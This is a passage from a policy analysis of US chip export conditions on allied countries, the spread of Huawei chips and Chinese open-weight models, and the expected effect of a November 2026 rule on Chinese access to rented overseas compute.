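There seem to be no public figures on how many AI chips allied countries buy from non-American designers, but the indirect evidence suggests very few. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet Chinese demand and had no plan for a full international launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei supplied limited numbers to some countries with strong demand, but did not name them.

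For Huawei, chip quality may become a smaller obstacle than supply. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT, which would perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, in early 2027. Tom's Hardware compares this with 4,000 trillion for Nvidia's H200, but the H200 reaches that speed only with sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros. If Huawei's figure doesn't also rely on sparsity, the two chips would be about equally fast without it. Huawei would still be years behind Nvidia's best chips, but a government that mainly wants to run models that are already trained might accept that.

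China is switching suppliers much faster. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Allies would benefit only if Chinese factories made more chips than China needed.

Chinese models have already spread widely abroad. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports that by May 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many companies' models. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to try new models, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The research firm Gartner predicts that half of the world's corporations will have adopted Chinese AI by 2027, up from 5 per cent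 in 2025, according to Global Times. That figure would include a company that used a Chinese model for one small task.

Neither number shows that American pressure caused the change. Chinese models are also popular with small and medium-sized businesses in the United States, according to Business Standard. Those businesses face no export controls and choose the models for their low price. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare countries that Washington had threatened with similar countries that it had not, looking at adoption before and after the threat. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

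### The case for conditional access

Supporters of conditions on chip sales can argue that controls on sales to China are not enough. If IFP is right, rented and smuggled chips together provide more than two-fifths of China's compute. Much of that compute comes through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Washington needs help from governments and datacentre owners. A company that gets chips without conditions has little reason to check who its customers are.

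The conditions can also be cheap for an honest buyer to meet. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that complying with the November rule could be as simple as collecting basic information about customers. Export lawyers expect it to take more work, but checking customers still costs much less than building an American datacentre.

Allies have almost no other source of advanced chips now, so Washington can ask for more than it could in 2030. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese developers, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and evasion of the controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's dependence on foreign markets gives a coalition of trusted countries further leverage. China could respond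 by restricting exports of minerals, magnets and batteries, so the coalition would need to prepare for shortages.

Critics can accept most of this argument and still object to what Washington asks for, because the argument supports customer checks, inspections and matching controls on chipmaking machines, but not demands for investment or purchases. American policy on chip sales to China also weakens the argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. No plausible lapse in Malaysia would give China that much computing power.

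### The case that pressure defeats itself

Opponents argue that each use of the leverage weakens the next. Allies that feel threatened will pay for alternatives that would otherwise be too expensive, as Farrell and Newman expected of states facing pressure through a hub. Those investments raise A in the bargaining condition. Once a country has trained engineers to use another supplier's chips and written software for them, it will not quickly return to Nvidia, even if Washington drops its demands.

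Washington may also be losing allies' trust, which it needs for more important requests, such as Dutch help in monitoring ASML's exports or Singaporean investigations of shell companies. Governments have less reason to share what they find if they expect new demands whatever they do. If so, the damage would appear slowly, as allies open fewer investigations and write standards without the United States.

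Supporters can reply that the alternatives are still mostly American. Even the EU's planned AI gigafactories would probably run on Nvidia chips. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before Washington pressed its allies, so milder treatment of Malaysia would not have stopped Huawei from improving.

The reply is convincing for chips over the next few years, but not for models, because a company can switch to a Chinese open-weight model without buying new chips. The June 2026 restriction on Fable therefore probably did more than the threats over chips to encourage a switch to Chinese alternatives. Washington can reduce this risk by keeping its conditions narrow and publishing them in advance, so allies that meet them can count on keeping access.

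### What the November 2026 rule will change

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the rule on rented compute, because existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences and BIS has not published how many it will grant. In ChinaTalk's model, which runs to the end of 2028, each additional 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most useful compute by a little over a month. Stopping half would delay it by five to six months. The delay in the quality of China's AI models would probably be shorter.

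A generous reading of the exemption for recommender systems could greatly reduce the effect. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the chips at those sites were used only to recommend videos, much of the known rented compute would stay available.

Chinese companies also have other options. They could rent compute in the United States, which the Carnegie Endowment had warned might happen if Washington restricted only foreign datacentres. Middlemen might find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also let in the roughly 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would replace about half the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

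The first reports suggest that the rule matters to Chinese developers. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027 (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president also expects slower training. But American companies began to block distillation more aggressively at about the same time, so if a model is late, it will be unclear which measure delayed it.

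The number of licences BIS grants by February and power use at the three Johor sites would be better evidence. If the sites stay busy, researchers will still need to know who is renting the chips.
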